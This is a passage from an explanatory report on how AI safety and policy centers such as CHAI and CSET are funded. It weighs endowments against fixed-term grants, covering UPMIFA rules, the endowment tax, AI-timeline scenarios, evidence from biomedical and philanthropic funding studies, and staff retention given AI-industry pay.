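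UPMIFA sets no fixed payout rate. A university may spend what is prudent after considering factors such as how long the fund should last, inflation, expected returns and its other resources. States can add a rule that spending more than 7 percent of a fund's average value in one year is presumed imprudent unless the charity gives evidence otherwise. California, CHAI's home state, has this rule (California Code, 2023). UPMIFA's drafters had seen evidence that few funds could sustain spending more than 5 percent, and they did not mean that 7 percent was safe.

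A ten-year fund has to pay out almost 13 percent of its value in the first year, so the donor needs to put the ten-year term in writing. UPMIFA allows fixed terms, and its drafters gave the example of a gift to be spent over 20 years. But if the agreement only uses a word like "endowment", or only directs the charity to spend the income, without stating a term, the law will treat the fund as permanent.

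A donor who later regrets a restriction can release the university from it in writing, but the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws noted that such a release can't change which charity benefits. If an American center left its university, as FHI's governance team left Oxford, it could not take its endowment with only the donor's consent.

A fund's purpose can also become obsolete. A court may change the purpose of a fund if that purpose has become unlawful, impracticable, impossible to achieve or wasteful. The university has to notify the state attorney general but not the donor. The new use must be consistent with the charitable purposes in the original gift, and the court can order the university to pay the money to another institution.

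The drafters give the example of a university that closes its nursing school and still has a nursing scholarship fund, one small and old enough to be changed without a court's approval. The university might use the money for scholarships for other students, but could not build a football stadium with it. Similarly, a court might let a university use an AI safety endowment to study the dangers of some other technology. A donor can make this easier by defining the purpose broadly, for example as "security and emerging technology", which would probably stay relevant longer than "human-compatible AI".

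### Does the endowment tax apply?

The 2025 increase in the federal tax on university endowments would not apply to an endowment for CHAI, and probably not to one for CSET. The tax is 1.4, 4 or 8 percent of investment income, depending on the university's wealth per student. Under the U.S. Code's *Excise tax based on investment income of private colleges and universities*, a university pays only if it has at least 3,000 tuition-paying students and at least $500,000 in assets per student, not counting assets it uses directly for its work. State universities, including Berkeley, are exempt. The new rates apply to tax years that begin after December 31, 2025.

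Georgetown is private, so whether it will pay the new rates depends on its wealth per student. Baum does not name it among the universities that will, but her list is incomplete. A $333 million gift for CSET would make little difference. Even if Georgetown had only 10,000 students, far fewer than it has, the gift would add about $33,000 per student.

The tax would matter most at the richest universities. Baum mentions estimates that Princeton, Yale, MIT and possibly Stanford would pay the top rate. An 8 percent tax would reduce a 7.3 percent return by about 0.6 percentage points, so an endowment that could have paid out 4.5 percent could pay out only about 3.9 percent. Funding CSET's budget would then require an endowment of $383 million.

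A large gift can also raise the tax rate on investment income unrelated to the center, because each rate applies to all of a university's investment income, including the part below the threshold. For a university with 5,000 students and an endowment of $735,000 per student, a $333 million gift would raise the rate from 1.4 percent to 4 percent. With a return of 7.3 percent, the university's yearly tax would rise by about $8 million, more than half of what the center spends each year.

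Putting the money in a separate organization may not avoid the tax. The law also counts the assets of organizations that a university controls, and of some that exist to support it. Faegre Drinker (2025), a law firm, notes that the Treasury must also write rules against restructuring endowments to avoid the tax. An independent center funded by one donor's endowment could face a different tax, the 1.39 percent that private foundations pay on investment income. That would lower its return by about a tenth of a percentage point.

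Ordinary grants mostly avoid these taxes because centers spend the money before it earns much. When Congress created the university tax in 2017, Harvard Magazine's *Congress taxes Harvard, other endowments* suggested that donors might come to prefer fixed-term grants to permanent gifts. But for a center at Georgetown or Berkeley, the price of an endowment is a much bigger obstacle than the tax.

### Have donors endowed AI centers?

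Several very large gifts have funded AI institutes, but the best-known gifts were mainly for buildings or came with no requirement to preserve the capital.

In 2019 Stephen Schwarzman, who runs the investment firm Blackstone, gave Oxford £150 million. University of Oxford's *University announces unprecedented investment in the Humanities* describes a new building for seven humanities subjects, with a library, a 500-seat concert hall and a home for a new Institute for Ethics in AI. Oxford planned to use the announcement to start raising more money for the building and its programs. Schwarzman gave another £25 million, which Oxford announced when the city approved the plans, and another £10 million in 2023, according to University of Oxford's *Groundbreaking ceremony marks start of Schwarzman Centre construction* (2023). The building opened in the fall of 2025.

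The total of £185 million is almost 14 times Open Philanthropy's largest grant to FHI, but Oxford does not appear to have said how much of it is for the Institute for Ethics in AI or whether any of that is an endowment. The institute therefore has a permanent home but may not have a permanent income. According to its *About the Institute*, it was launched in 2021 and belongs to the Faculty of Philosophy, which had frozen FHI's hiring the year before.

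The gift behind Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society is similar. Gerald Schwartz and Heather Reisman gave the University of Toronto $100 million in 2019, presumably in Canadian dollars. U of T News' *Landmark $100-million gift to the University of Toronto* said the money would help build a 750,000-square-foot complex for AI, biomedicine and new companies. The University of Toronto said the gift would also support the institute's launch. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Gerald Schwartz & Heather Reisman* credits the couple with making the institute possible, but launch funding can cover only a few years. Without a published breakdown of the gift, outsiders can't tell how long the institute could run on its share.

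The Future of Life Institute, one of Russell's early funders, received a very different kind of gift. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it a holding of the cryptocurrency Shiba Inu worth hundreds of millions of dollars at the time. No known condition requires the institute to keep the capital, so the gift is best understood as a large sum that its board can spend as fast or as slowly as it chooses. The board could invest the money and spend only the returns, but that would not make it an endowment under UPMIFA's definition, because a future board could still spend it all.

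Donors have been more willing to endow a single post. In 2024 Oxford established the Ashall Professorship in AI for the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. The University of Oxford (2024) said the post continued a "centuries-old tradition of permanent professorships". The Dieter Schwarz Foundation, a German funder, has supported AI posts at the Oxford Internet Institute, and the foundation's managing director spoke of "the endowment of these professorships", according to the University of Oxford.

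In 2025 and 2026, no AI safety or policy center appears to have announced an endowment for its whole budget. Some agreements may be private, and universities do not always say whether a gift is permanent. But the largest known grants of 2026, such as those to Resolution, Redwood Research and Epoch AI, are all meant to be spent rather than held as endowments.

### The case for a permanent fund

Universities defend endowments mainly by pointing to the people who will need them later. Baum writes that endowments let a university keep operating over the long run and support successive generations of students, and that this extra income disappears if the university spends the capital. A center can similarly argue that a government may need advice on AI in 2045 as much as it does now, and that the donor who cares about it today may by then be dead or interested in something else.

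An endowment also lets a center offer permanent jobs. A professor may stay for 30 years, and paying for that job with five-year grants would take six in a row, any of which could end early. The director would not have to spend years looking for other donors, as CSET's directors have since 2024, or wonder how a report will affect the next grant. A donor who plans to give away a whole fortune may also like an endowment, because it can keep funding the center after the donor's own foundation has closed.

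An endowment has these benefits, but it protects a center only from losing its donor. It would not have helped FHI, because Oxford would have held even more money that the institute could not use, and the institute would have found it harder to leave Oxford.

A donor can get some of the benefits for much less by endowing only part of a center. At $240,000 to $300,000 a year for each employee, endowing one permanent post costs about $5 million to $7 million. Five would cost around $30 million, and renewals could pay for everyone else. The center would have a core of people who can stay if the donor leaves, although they might have no data team or support staff. CHAI already has such a core in its professors.

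### The case for spending sooner

Some critics of endowments think universities save too much. Baum, citing the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, relates the argument that a dollar spent on students today may do more for society than a dollar invested in financial markets and spent later. She adds that economists disagree, and that the right balance probably differs between institutions.

The argument is stronger for AI centers because the field is young and one donor supplies much of its money. The $333 million that would endow one center of CSET's size could run nearly three such centers for ten years. If the donor does not know which kind of center works best, it may learn more from three attempts than from one permanent institution.

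A permanent center may also drift as its founders leave and successors with other interests take over, and nobody outside can refuse the next grant. With renewals, the center and its funder have to ask every few years whether the work is still useful. With an endowment, the university could keep a weak center open because closing it would require permission from the donor or a court to use the money differently. When GPI closed, its leaders did not have to find a new purpose for a permanent fund.

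The boldest argument against an endowment comes from people who expect transformative AI soon, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They want to spend the money before it arrives, because afterward it may be too late to influence how companies build it or how governments control it. If transformative AI arrived in exactly ten years, CSET's endowment would have paid out $150 million and would still hold the full $333 million, which could no longer fund work in the years before transformative AI.

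### How far does this depend on the forecast?

A simple model shows that the answer depends a great deal on how soon transformative AI is likely to arrive. In the model, the chance of it arriving is the same every year, and a center's work is worth nothing after that. The last two columns show how much of the original gift, on average, pays for work done before transformative AI arrives. Later payments are counted at their value on the day of the gift, assuming a real return of 4.5 percent.

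| Chance of arrival each year | Even odds that it has arrived | Endowment | Ten-year fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | After 69 years | 81 percent | 95 percent |
| 2 percent | After 34 years | 68 percent | 90 percent |
| 5 percent | After 14 years | 45 percent | 78 percent |
| 10 percent | After 7 years | 28 percent | 61 percent |
| 20 percent | After 3 years | 15 percent | 38 percent |

At 1 percent a year, an endowment funds about 15 percent less useful work per dollar than a ten-year fund. That loss could be worth accepting to avoid ever having to ask for a renewal. At 10 percent a year, an endowment funds less than half as much, and a donor would need very little confidence that it would keep giving to choose the endowment. Someone who thinks 2040 is about as likely as not is near the 5 percent row, where an endowment funds a little over 40 percent less.

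The assumption that the work becomes worthless is probably too pessimistic, at least for policy. Governments would still have to decide who may use very capable systems and how to supervise them, and a center with 20 years of experience could be especially useful then. If work after the arrival is worth half as much as work before it, the endowment's figure at 10 percent a year rises from 28 to 64 percent, compared with 80 percent for the ten-year fund. The case for urgency is stronger for technical research on how to build safe systems, because that research is of little use if the systems already exist and nobody can change them. The same forecast can therefore be a good reason not to endow CHAI but a weaker one not to endow CSET.

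The argument also depends on a center being able to use the money now, and CHAI and FHI often could not. Giving either of them an endowment's worth of money to spend within five years would not have produced five times the research. A donor could support other groups instead, but if those also struggle to hire, investing some of the money means giving up little research now.

Investment returns are harder to judge. NACUBO and Commonfund attributed the strong returns of 2025 partly to investors' enthusiasm for AI, so university endowments already gain from progress in AI. If transformative AI makes companies far more valuable, an endowment could be worth several times as much just when a policy center has the most to do. It could also lose much of its value if AI disappoints, though the center's work would then be less urgent.

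A donor who is unsure about the date doesn't have to make a permanent choice. Since the terms of a gift can override UPMIFA's usual spending rules, the agreement could set a normal payout of 4.5 percent and let the center spend its capital if AI advances quickly. The donor and the university would have to agree in advance on who makes that decision, because a university deciding alone may prefer to keep the money.

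An early arrival date is a much weaker reason to avoid five-year grants than to avoid an endowment. Even at a 10 percent chance of arrival each year, a center with a five-year grant would do about 74 percent of its work in time. A funder who holds that forecast has good reason to refuse a center an endowment, but little reason to make it apply for money every year or two.

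## Does longer funding change what a center works on?

Applying for money every year or two takes staff time and may also change what a center studies. Supporters of long general grants argue that a center with a secure income can choose questions that are unfashionable or take years to answer, while short project grants lead it to choose whatever funders will pay for next. The best evidence comes from biomedical research, where scientists with long, flexible funding took more risks and wrote a larger number of highly cited papers. But those scientists also had generous budgets, and a panel had picked them for their promise, so the length of their funding may explain only part of the difference.

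Anecdotes from AI centers fit the claim. FHI's first researchers sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills, and Dewey Murdick said general support let CSET's staff pursue the most important ones. Both accounts come from insiders, and nobody knows what either center would have studied with different funding.

### Two ways of paying biomedical scientists

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private nonprofit, with similar scientists on standard grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US government funder of biomedical research.

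| | Howard Hughes | Standard NIH grant |
|---|---|---|
| Usual term | Five years, typically renewed at least once | Three years |
| What it supports | A scientist, who may change direction | A particular project |
| First review | Lenient about early failure | As strict as any other |
| If the funder stops | Two more years of declining support | The money runs out |

In 1980, NIH reviewers advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop a plan to alter genes in mammalian cells. He put nearly all his effort into it anyway, knowing that his project grant funding would end if he had no good results in time. The plan worked, and he shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007. Other scientists may well have followed such advice.

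The study followed 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed from 1993 to 1995. The initial comparison group was 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes, who mostly relied on NIH grants. The HHMI scientists already had better publication records, so comparing the groups directly would have been unfair. Azoulay and colleagues therefore estimated each scientist's chance of appointment from earlier highly cited papers, NIH funding, field, sex and other characteristics. They dropped 49 people who had no close counterpart in the other group, which left 69 HHMI scientists and 348 prizewinners.

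In their preferred estimates, they weighted each prizewinner by p/(1 − p), where p is the chance of appointment, so someone with a 50 percent chance counted nine times as much as someone with a 10 percent chance. They then compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, which removes any lasting difference in talent or personality.

Appointment raised a scientist's total number of papers by 39 percent, the number among the most-cited 5 percent of papers in the life sciences by 55 percent, and the number among the top 1 percent by 97 percent. The Howard Hughes scientists also published 35 percent more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. They moved further from their old topics than the prizewinners did, with about 10 percent less overlap between the keywords on their earlier and later papers.

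The failures are important evidence that Howard Hughes did not simply pick rising stars, who would be expected to have more successes but not more flops. The two groups' output began to diverge only four or five years after the appointments, about when the funder of a new center has to decide on a renewal.

Selection may still bias the comparison, because the weights correct only for characteristics the researchers could measure. The panel may have spotted scientists who were about to try something new before their papers showed it. Universities nominated scientists, who could not apply for an appointment themselves, but adventurous students could still choose to join Howard Hughes laboratories.

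The study also can't separate the effect of the five-year term from the effects of the other support that came with it. Howard Hughes scientists had large budgets, freedom to change projects and detailed advice from leading researchers. Per dollar, they published no more papers than NIH-funded scientists. Azoulay and colleagues also warned that the results might not hold for less exceptional scientists, and most centers cannot hire only exceptional ones.

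### What professors say they would do

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) randomly varied the size and length of hypothetical grants to separate the effect of money from that of time. They emailed 131,672 professors at about 150 American institutions and analyzed answers from 4,175. Each professor read about a grant of $100,000 to $2 million, lasting two to ten years, and picked from a list of five the two most important changes it would allow.

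The table gives the effects in percentage points, calculated from Myers and Tham's estimates.

| Change | Share who picked it | If the grant lasts twice as long | If the grant is twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work faster | 36% | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Take on riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Move in new directions | 33% | +0.6 | −1.1 |
| Enlarge current projects | 61% | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| Be more accurate | 17% | +1.2 | −0.2 |

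Only three of these effects were statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests: both effects on speed, and the effect of a larger grant on current projects. The average effect of grant length on risk was close to zero, but doubling the length raised the appeal of riskier projects by about 7 points more among tenured professors than among the rest.

The professors also cared much more about money than time. On average, they would have given up only about $50,000 for an extra year, from grants that averaged almost $800,000. Myers and Tham concluded that a grant's design probably affects who applies more than what the winners do. A long founding grant might likewise change a center's research mainly by attracting different people.

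These are predictions about hypothetical funding, and only about 3 percent of the professors emailed completed the survey. They also apply better to CHAI, whose investigators are professors, than to CSET. A CSET analyst's salary may depend on the center's main grant, so a longer grant would provide some of the security that tenured professors already have. It could therefore encourage more risk-taking than the survey's results for untenured professors suggest.

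### What nonprofits did with flexible money

Devex reported that the Ford Foundation's own review found it was mostly giving two-year project grants, even to long-term partners. In 2016 Ford launched BUILD, which gave social justice organizations five years of flexible funding, including money to strengthen their management and finances. BUILD reached more than 560 organizations in 47 countries, according to the foundation.

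Ford commissioned two evaluations of BUILD from the consulting firm NIRAS. *BUILD Developmental Evaluation* (Bisiaux, Dwyer-Voss and colleagues, 2022) drew on 229 grantees. *Longitudinal evaluation of BUILD* (Dwyer-Voss, Bisiaux and colleagues, 2025) is based on 110 complete answers to a survey sent to 289 grantees and on interviews with leaders of 27 organizations. The share of grantees who said BUILD had contributed to their impact "to a large extent" rose from 70 percent in 2021 to 83 percent in 2024.

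These figures reflect grantees' opinions of a funder that many hoped would fund them again. Only five of the 110 knew they would get nothing more from Ford. The evaluation also had no control group, and the evaluators could not separate BUILD's effect from that of other funders' flexible grants.

The interviews give better evidence on the choice of work. In 20 of the 27, leaders said BUILD had paid for things no other funder would support, though these included internal needs as well as programs. Fundar, a Mexican research and advocacy group, used the money to help the families of 43 students who disappeared in 2014, which was a new area of work for it. Grantees more commonly built on existing work. In the survey, 70 percent said BUILD had helped them consolidate or deepen it, which fits Myers and Tham's finding that larger grants favor current projects.

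Grantees lost some of the benefit well before the money ran out. Bisiaux and colleagues found that some began cutting back their BUILD investments in year three because they expected the grant to end, while others ran their organizations as if Ford would renew it. By 2024, 38 percent said that uncertainty about future BUILD funding had disrupted their planning, up from 25 percent in 2021. A center with a five-year grant may therefore feel free to start slow projects for only two or three years.

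Of the 32 organizations with a second BUILD grant, 91 percent said BUILD had contributed greatly to their impact, compared with 77 percent of the 26 still waiting to hear about further funding. These groups are small, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Ford may also have renewed the organizations that were already doing best. Devex later reported that Ford was ending BUILD as a program but would make flexible support part of most of its grantmaking.

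Few nonprofits get this kind of money. The Center for Effective Philanthropy, a nonprofit that studies donors, found that only 12.4 percent of grants in its data from the decade before the pandemic were both unrestricted and for more than one year. *New Attitudes, Old Practices* (Buteau, Marotta and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey, also paid for by Ford, that asked 212 nonprofit leaders about the benefits of such grants. Leaders most often mentioned planning for the future (66 percent), followed by focusing on their work (30 percent). Neither answer shows that they chose different work. A later post by the Center argued that foundations still gave much less multiyear flexible funding than their stated beliefs suggested.

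### MacKenzie Scott's gifts and the feared drop in income

MacKenzie Scott has gone further than Ford, giving more than $19 billion in five years with no restrictions on how recipients spend it and few or none on when. For *Breaking the Mold* (2025), Smith Arrillaga, Buteau and colleagues surveyed 813 recipients, 43 percent of those they invited. The median gift was $5 million, equal to 77 percent of the organization's budget in the previous year.

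The survey covered one behavior that bears directly on the claim: turning down money. Since receiving the gift, 10 percent of recipients had refused at least one grant because it did not fit their values and strategy, and 4 percent had refused one because it was restricted. Another 29 percent said they now looked for funding that fitted them better, though these groups may overlap. These are also self-reports, but a leader can recall refusing a grant more reliably than judge how much a gift increased the organization's impact. Most recipients had refused nothing, so the gifts seem to have changed what only a minority of organizations would accept money for.

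Critics feared that recipients would expand and then face a sudden drop in income. Seven percent of leaders expected a lot of difficulty covering the continuing costs of work the gift had paid for, and 21 percent expected some. Tax filings support their optimism so far. Two years after the gift, recipients' cash reserves covered twice as many months of spending as those of similar nonprofits. But their expenses had also grown by nearly 50 percent, compared with about 25 percent for the others.

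It is too early to say that the recipients avoided a drop. Only 15 percent had spent their whole gift, and even those who received theirs in 2020 had typically spent only 60 percent. Fortune (2025) reported that the feared consequences had not happened, "at least not yet". Scott's team had also looked for organizations with stable finances and good track records, so recipients might have done better than similar nonprofits even without her money. The Center for Effective Philanthropy had received $10 million from Scott, although other donors paid for the study.

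An AI center could face a much larger drop in funding than a typical recipient of a Scott gift. Spread over three years, the median Scott gift would add about a quarter to an organization's previous yearly budget, whereas CSET relied on one donor for most of its money.

### What this could mean for an AI center

No study appears to have compared AI centers in this way, and there are too few of them for a good statistical test. Only 8 percent of the Scott recipients surveyed described themselves as research organizations. The evidence from other fields therefore gives reasons to expect certain pressures at an AI center, but doesn't measure how strong they are.

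| Source of money | What a center can do with it | Where it may pull the research |
|---|---|---|
| One five-year general grant | Start work that may take years or fail, and change topics without asking | Toward the donor's interests, especially near renewal |
| Many project grants | Study questions that funders have already agreed to pay for | Toward topics that are popular with funders now |
| Membership fees | Spend freely, after providing briefings and other benefits | Toward questions that members find useful |
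| Company gifts | Spend freely, if the gift has no conditions | Away from findings that could annoy the company |

Replacing general support with project grants can take a lot of time. Myers and Tham put the median grant at large American research universities at $300,000 over three years. A center that spends $2.4 million a year, the annual average of CHAI's renewal, would need 24 such grants at once and eight new ones each year. Myers and Tham also cite success rates of 10 to 20 percent at major funding agencies. Even at 20 percent, the center would have to write 40 applications a year. Private foundations may accept a larger share, but each application still commits the center to a topic before the research begins. That makes it hard to study a question nobody is asking yet, although a center can sometimes include early work on one in a larger project.

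A center with 24 grants can lose one after publishing something unpopular and keep going. A center with one general grant has more freedom from day to day but less protection after a serious disagreement with its funder.

CSET's change of donors could eventually provide a test. A researcher could measure how much the subjects of CSET's reports changed after 2024, as Azoulay and colleagues did with keywords, and compare the result with changes at think tanks whose funding stayed the same.

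### The case for a deadline

A center that must apply again in two years has to produce something by then, and its funder can stop paying for work that is going badly. Myers and Tham suggest that long grants may be rare partly because funders sensibly pay in stages, learning about a risky project before they commit more. Buteau and colleagues surveyed 168 foundation chief executives, who most often thought single-year grants were better for responding to new opportunities. Foundation leaders in 2006 had tended to think that project grants made grantees more accountable than general support did, but the executives in this survey no longer did.

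The Howard Hughes results are compatible with a deadline, provided it comes late enough. The institute ended 15.5 percent of appointments at the first review and 28 percent of the remainder at the second. A scientist's recent papers had little effect on the first decision but a clear effect on the second. In the theory behind the study, early leniency and later rewards are both necessary, because tolerance of early failure encourages people to explore and rewards for later success discourage them from coasting. A funder could copy this by judging a center leniently after its first term and strictly after its second, and by promising transitional money if the funder leaves.

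Rapid change in AI is a better argument against long project grants than against long general-support grants. A center with general support can drop a topic as soon as it becomes obsolete, while one with a three-year project grant may have to ask the donor's permission or finish work that no longer matters. The donor loses some freedom, because money promised to one center can't go to a better one that opens later.

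Speed is a more serious problem for long grants. If the benefits take five years to appear, as they did in biomedical research, and transformative AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each year, the chance that it arrives before the benefits is about 40 percent. A policy center can probably produce useful results much sooner than a biology laboratory. But Myers and Tham's clearest finding about grant length was that professors with longer grants cared less about speed. They estimate that extending a grant from two years to ten would reduce the share who wanted to work faster by about 9 percentage points. This is a particular problem for research like CHAI's, which may gain the most from long funding but is worth the least if it arrives late.

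## Do long commitments help a center keep its staff?

Long-term funding may affect who stays at a center as well as what they study. It can keep people who would otherwise leave because their contracts were about to end, but it does much less to keep those who are offered several times their pay or far more computing power by an AI company. The best evidence on contracts again comes from biomedical research, where a delay of little more than a month in one federal grant pushed some people out of employment in the United States.

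### How an end date drives people away

A university can rarely promise a researcher a job that outlasts the grant paying for it. If a five-year grant begins in September 2026, the center can offer a five-year contract to someone who joins then, but only a two-year contract to someone who joins in September 2029. Short contracts put off good candidates, and people already at the center start looking for other work as their contracts run down.

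Staff with the best outside offers tend to leave first, because they gain the least by waiting for a renewal decision. They are often the people whose work persuaded the funder to support the center. When the funder considers renewal, it may find unfinished projects and nobody to lead the next ones. That would weaken the case for renewal and give the remaining staff more reason to leave.

An early renewal like CSET's in 2021 can prevent this, because staff never spend a final year not knowing whether more money will come. Long-term support can also make recruiting easier, as Open Philanthropy expected at CHAI, but not if the host university freezes hiring, as Oxford did at FHI.

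### The doctoral student who outlasts the grant

Doctoral students are the hardest to fit into a five-year grant, because a center can't shorten a degree to match its funding. Suppose a center opens in September 2026 with a five-year grant, spends its first year hiring and admits a student in the spring of its second year. A student who starts in fall 2028 and needs five years would finish in 2033, two years after the grant ends.

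| Academic year | Year of the grant | Year of the degree | Does the grant pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026–27 | 1 | | |
| 2027–28 | 2 | Student applies | |
| 2028–29 | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| 2029–30 | 4 | 2 | Yes |
| 2030–31 | 5 | 3 | Yes |
| 2031–32 | Ended | 4 | No |
| 2032–33 | Ended | 5 | No |

The grant covers three of the five years. Even if a student had started on the first day of the grant's second year, it would leave one year uncovered.

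The shortfall grows if the center keeps admitting students. If it admits one student in each of the grant's second, third and fourth years, it commits to 15 years of doctoral study, and the grant pays for only six of them. The center could stop admitting students after the second year, but then it would have no new students when the funder evaluated its training program.

The students would probably not have to leave. They might teach, win fellowships or work on a professor's other grants, and a center that has spent slowly may have money left over. But teaching takes time from research, and another grant may require a different topic. A center can admit students safely only if it sets aside money for their last years or someone else promises to pay for them.

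### What a short gap in funding does

*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens to laboratory staff when a grant renewal arrives late. It uses payroll records from 33 universities to identify who worked in which laboratory, and federal earnings and tax records to see what they did next. It covers the R01, the standard NIH grant for a research project, and counts a laboratory's funding as interrupted if more than 30 days passed between the end of one grant and the start of its renewal.

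Like the Howard Hughes study, this one compared changes over time between people in laboratories whose funding was interrupted and people in laboratories with continuous funding. The comparison can't rule out that some laboratories were already getting worse, which might have both delayed their renewals and driven people away.

In laboratories with only one R01, a funding interruption raised the chance that a person was not working in the United States by 3 percentage points, or 40 percent, implying a rise from about 7.5 percent to about 10.5 percent. Roughly half of the additional people not working there appeared to leave the country for good, and they became 90 percent less likely to publish in a given year. Those who kept working in the United States earned about 20 percent less than people with continuous funding.

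Graduate students and postdocs suffered most. In interviews with Tham and colleagues, researchers described giving staff six months' warning that money might run out and timing their hiring to the grant cycle. Six months is a quarter of a two-year grant but a tenth of a five-year grant.

The interruptions had no detectable effect in laboratories with several grants, presumably because another grant could pay people in the meantime. For a center with one main donor, a second source of money may therefore protect staff as well as a longer grant would, provided the center is allowed to spend it on salaries.

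The study did not compare long grants with short ones, but longer grants need fewer renewals, which leaves fewer chances for a funding gap. Over ten years, a center on two-year grants needs four renewals, while a center on five-year grants needs one. If each renewal had a one-in-five chance of arriving late, the center on two-year grants would have a 59 percent chance of at least one gap, compared with 20 percent for the center on five-year grants.

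These laboratories eventually got their money, so a center whose donor leaves for good would probably lose far more people. Conditions in biomedical research have also worsened since the study period. According to ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank in Washington, NIH awarded 24 percent fewer R01 grants in 2025 than expected. People who lose a job in one laboratory may therefore find fewer openings in others.

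### How common are fixed-term contracts?

At British universities, job security depends closely on the source of a salary. Sahin's *UK academia risks becoming a two-tier workforce* (2026) found that 64 percent of research-only staff had fixed-term contracts in 2024–25. The share was 6 percent among academics who both teach and do research, whose pay depends less on any single grant. Times Higher Education's *Teaching-only and temporary roles bear brunt of UK jobs cull* puts the number of research-only staff at 52,220, so about 33,000 were on fixed terms.

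Oxford, which housed FHI and GPI, relied even more on fixed-term contracts. *New report exposes 'gig-economy' reality of prestigious university research departments*, from the British university staff union UCU, puts the share of Oxford's research staff on them at 88 percent in 2021–22. An earlier study by the union's Cambridge branch found 69 percent on fixed-term contracts there and 13 percent on contracts of a year or less, according to Times Higher Education.

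Grants are only one reason universities use fixed-term contracts. Wonkhe, a British higher education website, found that universities also use them to cover absences, busy periods and uncertain demand. It noted that the number of research-only staff on such contracts was slowly falling. A university can still make a researcher on an open-ended contract redundant when the money runs out.

### What the centers offer

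In January 2026, CHAI advertised for an assistant research scientist to lead several projects and mentor doctoral students. UC Berkeley's *Assistant Research Scientist AI Safety Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered a one-year appointment that could be extended depending on performance and "continuation of appropriate funding". Without an extension, the scientist could leave before a new student's second year.

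The notice appeared exactly five years after the award of CHAI's renewal. One would expect a one-year contract from a center near the end of its funding, but it could also be Berkeley's normal practice for such posts. *CHAI Research Fellow (PhD Students)*, an undated, AI-written summary of another notice, describes a postdoctoral fellowship funded for two years and renewable for a third. The two jobs are too different to prove that CHAI's contracts have become shorter.

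Other Berkeley researchers face similar conditions. In August 2025 a laboratory affiliated with CHAI advertised a two-year postdoctoral post, which it could extend if performance and funding allowed (UC Berkeley, 2025).

At CSET, raising money is part of a senior researcher's job. The duties listed in CSET's *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead*, a job notice from September 2026, include contributing to proposals and reports for funders and meeting current and prospective funders. This gives donors direct contact with the people doing the work. It also takes up some of the lead's time, which might put off candidates with an offer from an employer that doesn't need grants.

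### The pay gap with AI companies

*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed figures on pay. The study links the publications of 42,000 AI researchers to US Census Bureau employment records. It defines "industry" as any employer outside higher education, so a researcher who left Berkeley for a nonprofit AI safety laboratory would count as having moved to industry.

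The table shows their figures beside the pay in the Berkeley notices, the ranges in a 2026 CSET notice, and a 2025 Fortune report on OpenAI. The figures for 2021 are in 2015 dollars.

| Job | Pay per year |
|---|---|
| Postdoc at a laboratory affiliated with CHAI, 2025 | Minimum of $69,073 to $77,030 |
| CSET research fellow, 2026 | $100,000 to $130,000 |
| CHAI assistant research scientist, 2026 | $124,200 to $156,000 |
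| CSET senior fellow, 2026 | $160,000 to $190,000 |
| University AI researcher at the edge of the top 1 percent, 2021 | $392,000 |
| Industry AI researcher at the edge of the top 1 percent, 2021 | $1.94 million |
| Some top OpenAI researchers, 2025 | More than $10 million |

The typical pay gap is much smaller than the gap at the top. Three years after moving to industry, AI researchers earned 63 percent more than similar researchers who had moved between universities, after accounting for what both groups earned before they moved.

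Departures rose along with pay. Akcigit and colleagues found that 6.6 percent of university AI researchers under 40 left for industry in 2021, up from about 4.4 percent in 2010. At the 2021 rate, a center that began with 20 such researchers would lose about six in five years. About 70 percent of those who left academia stayed in industry over the next five years, so a center can't count on getting many back.

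These data end before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, and some offers have since grown far larger. Meta reportedly offered one researcher $250 million over four years, according to Schneier on Security's *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science* (2026). One year of that package would be worth more than CSET's entire founding grant. Few people at a center will see an offer like this, but Fortune (2025) reported that some new PhDs with no professional experience were getting offers at levels once reserved for directors and executives.

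Companies also compete for people who don't build AI systems. Google and Anthropic hired three prominent economics professors between May and July 2026 to study AI's effect on jobs, according to Jewish World Review's *AI poaching*, a reprint of a Washington Post article. The article also described companies recruiting experts in philosophy and public policy, whose work is closer to that of a center like CSET.

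### How many departures could longer funding prevent?

Tenured professors offer a rough test, because they have the most secure jobs a university can give and many are leaving anyway. *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports The Atlantic's rough count of more than 80 current or former professors employed at four leading AI companies. One of them is Anca Dragan, an original CHAI investigator, who joined Google DeepMind for the data, computing power and budget she considered necessary for safety research on the most advanced systems. A longer grant to CHAI would not have given her these unless it had also been much larger.

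Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's business school, worried about losing professors to companies that offered more computing power, more data and the prospect of lucrative stock-market listings, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). The Berkeley computer scientist Joey Gonzalez expected most colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there. He said it would be very hard to give up a company's resources for a poorly equipped university laboratory, 张 reported in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* for a Chinese financial news site.

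Tenure may even make it easier to try a job at a company, since a professor on leave has a post to return to. A researcher on a one-year contract takes a bigger risk by staying than a tenured professor does, so longer funding should matter more to them.

Suppose a CHAI scientist earns $140,000, has a 30 percent chance of losing the job when the contract ends, and would then need six months to find another. The expected loss is 0.3 × $70,000, or $21,000. A company that paid 63 percent more would raise the scientist's salary by $88,000 a year, so a secure contract is worth about a quarter of that raise. If the company offered $1 million, the secure contract would be worth only about 2 percent of the raise.

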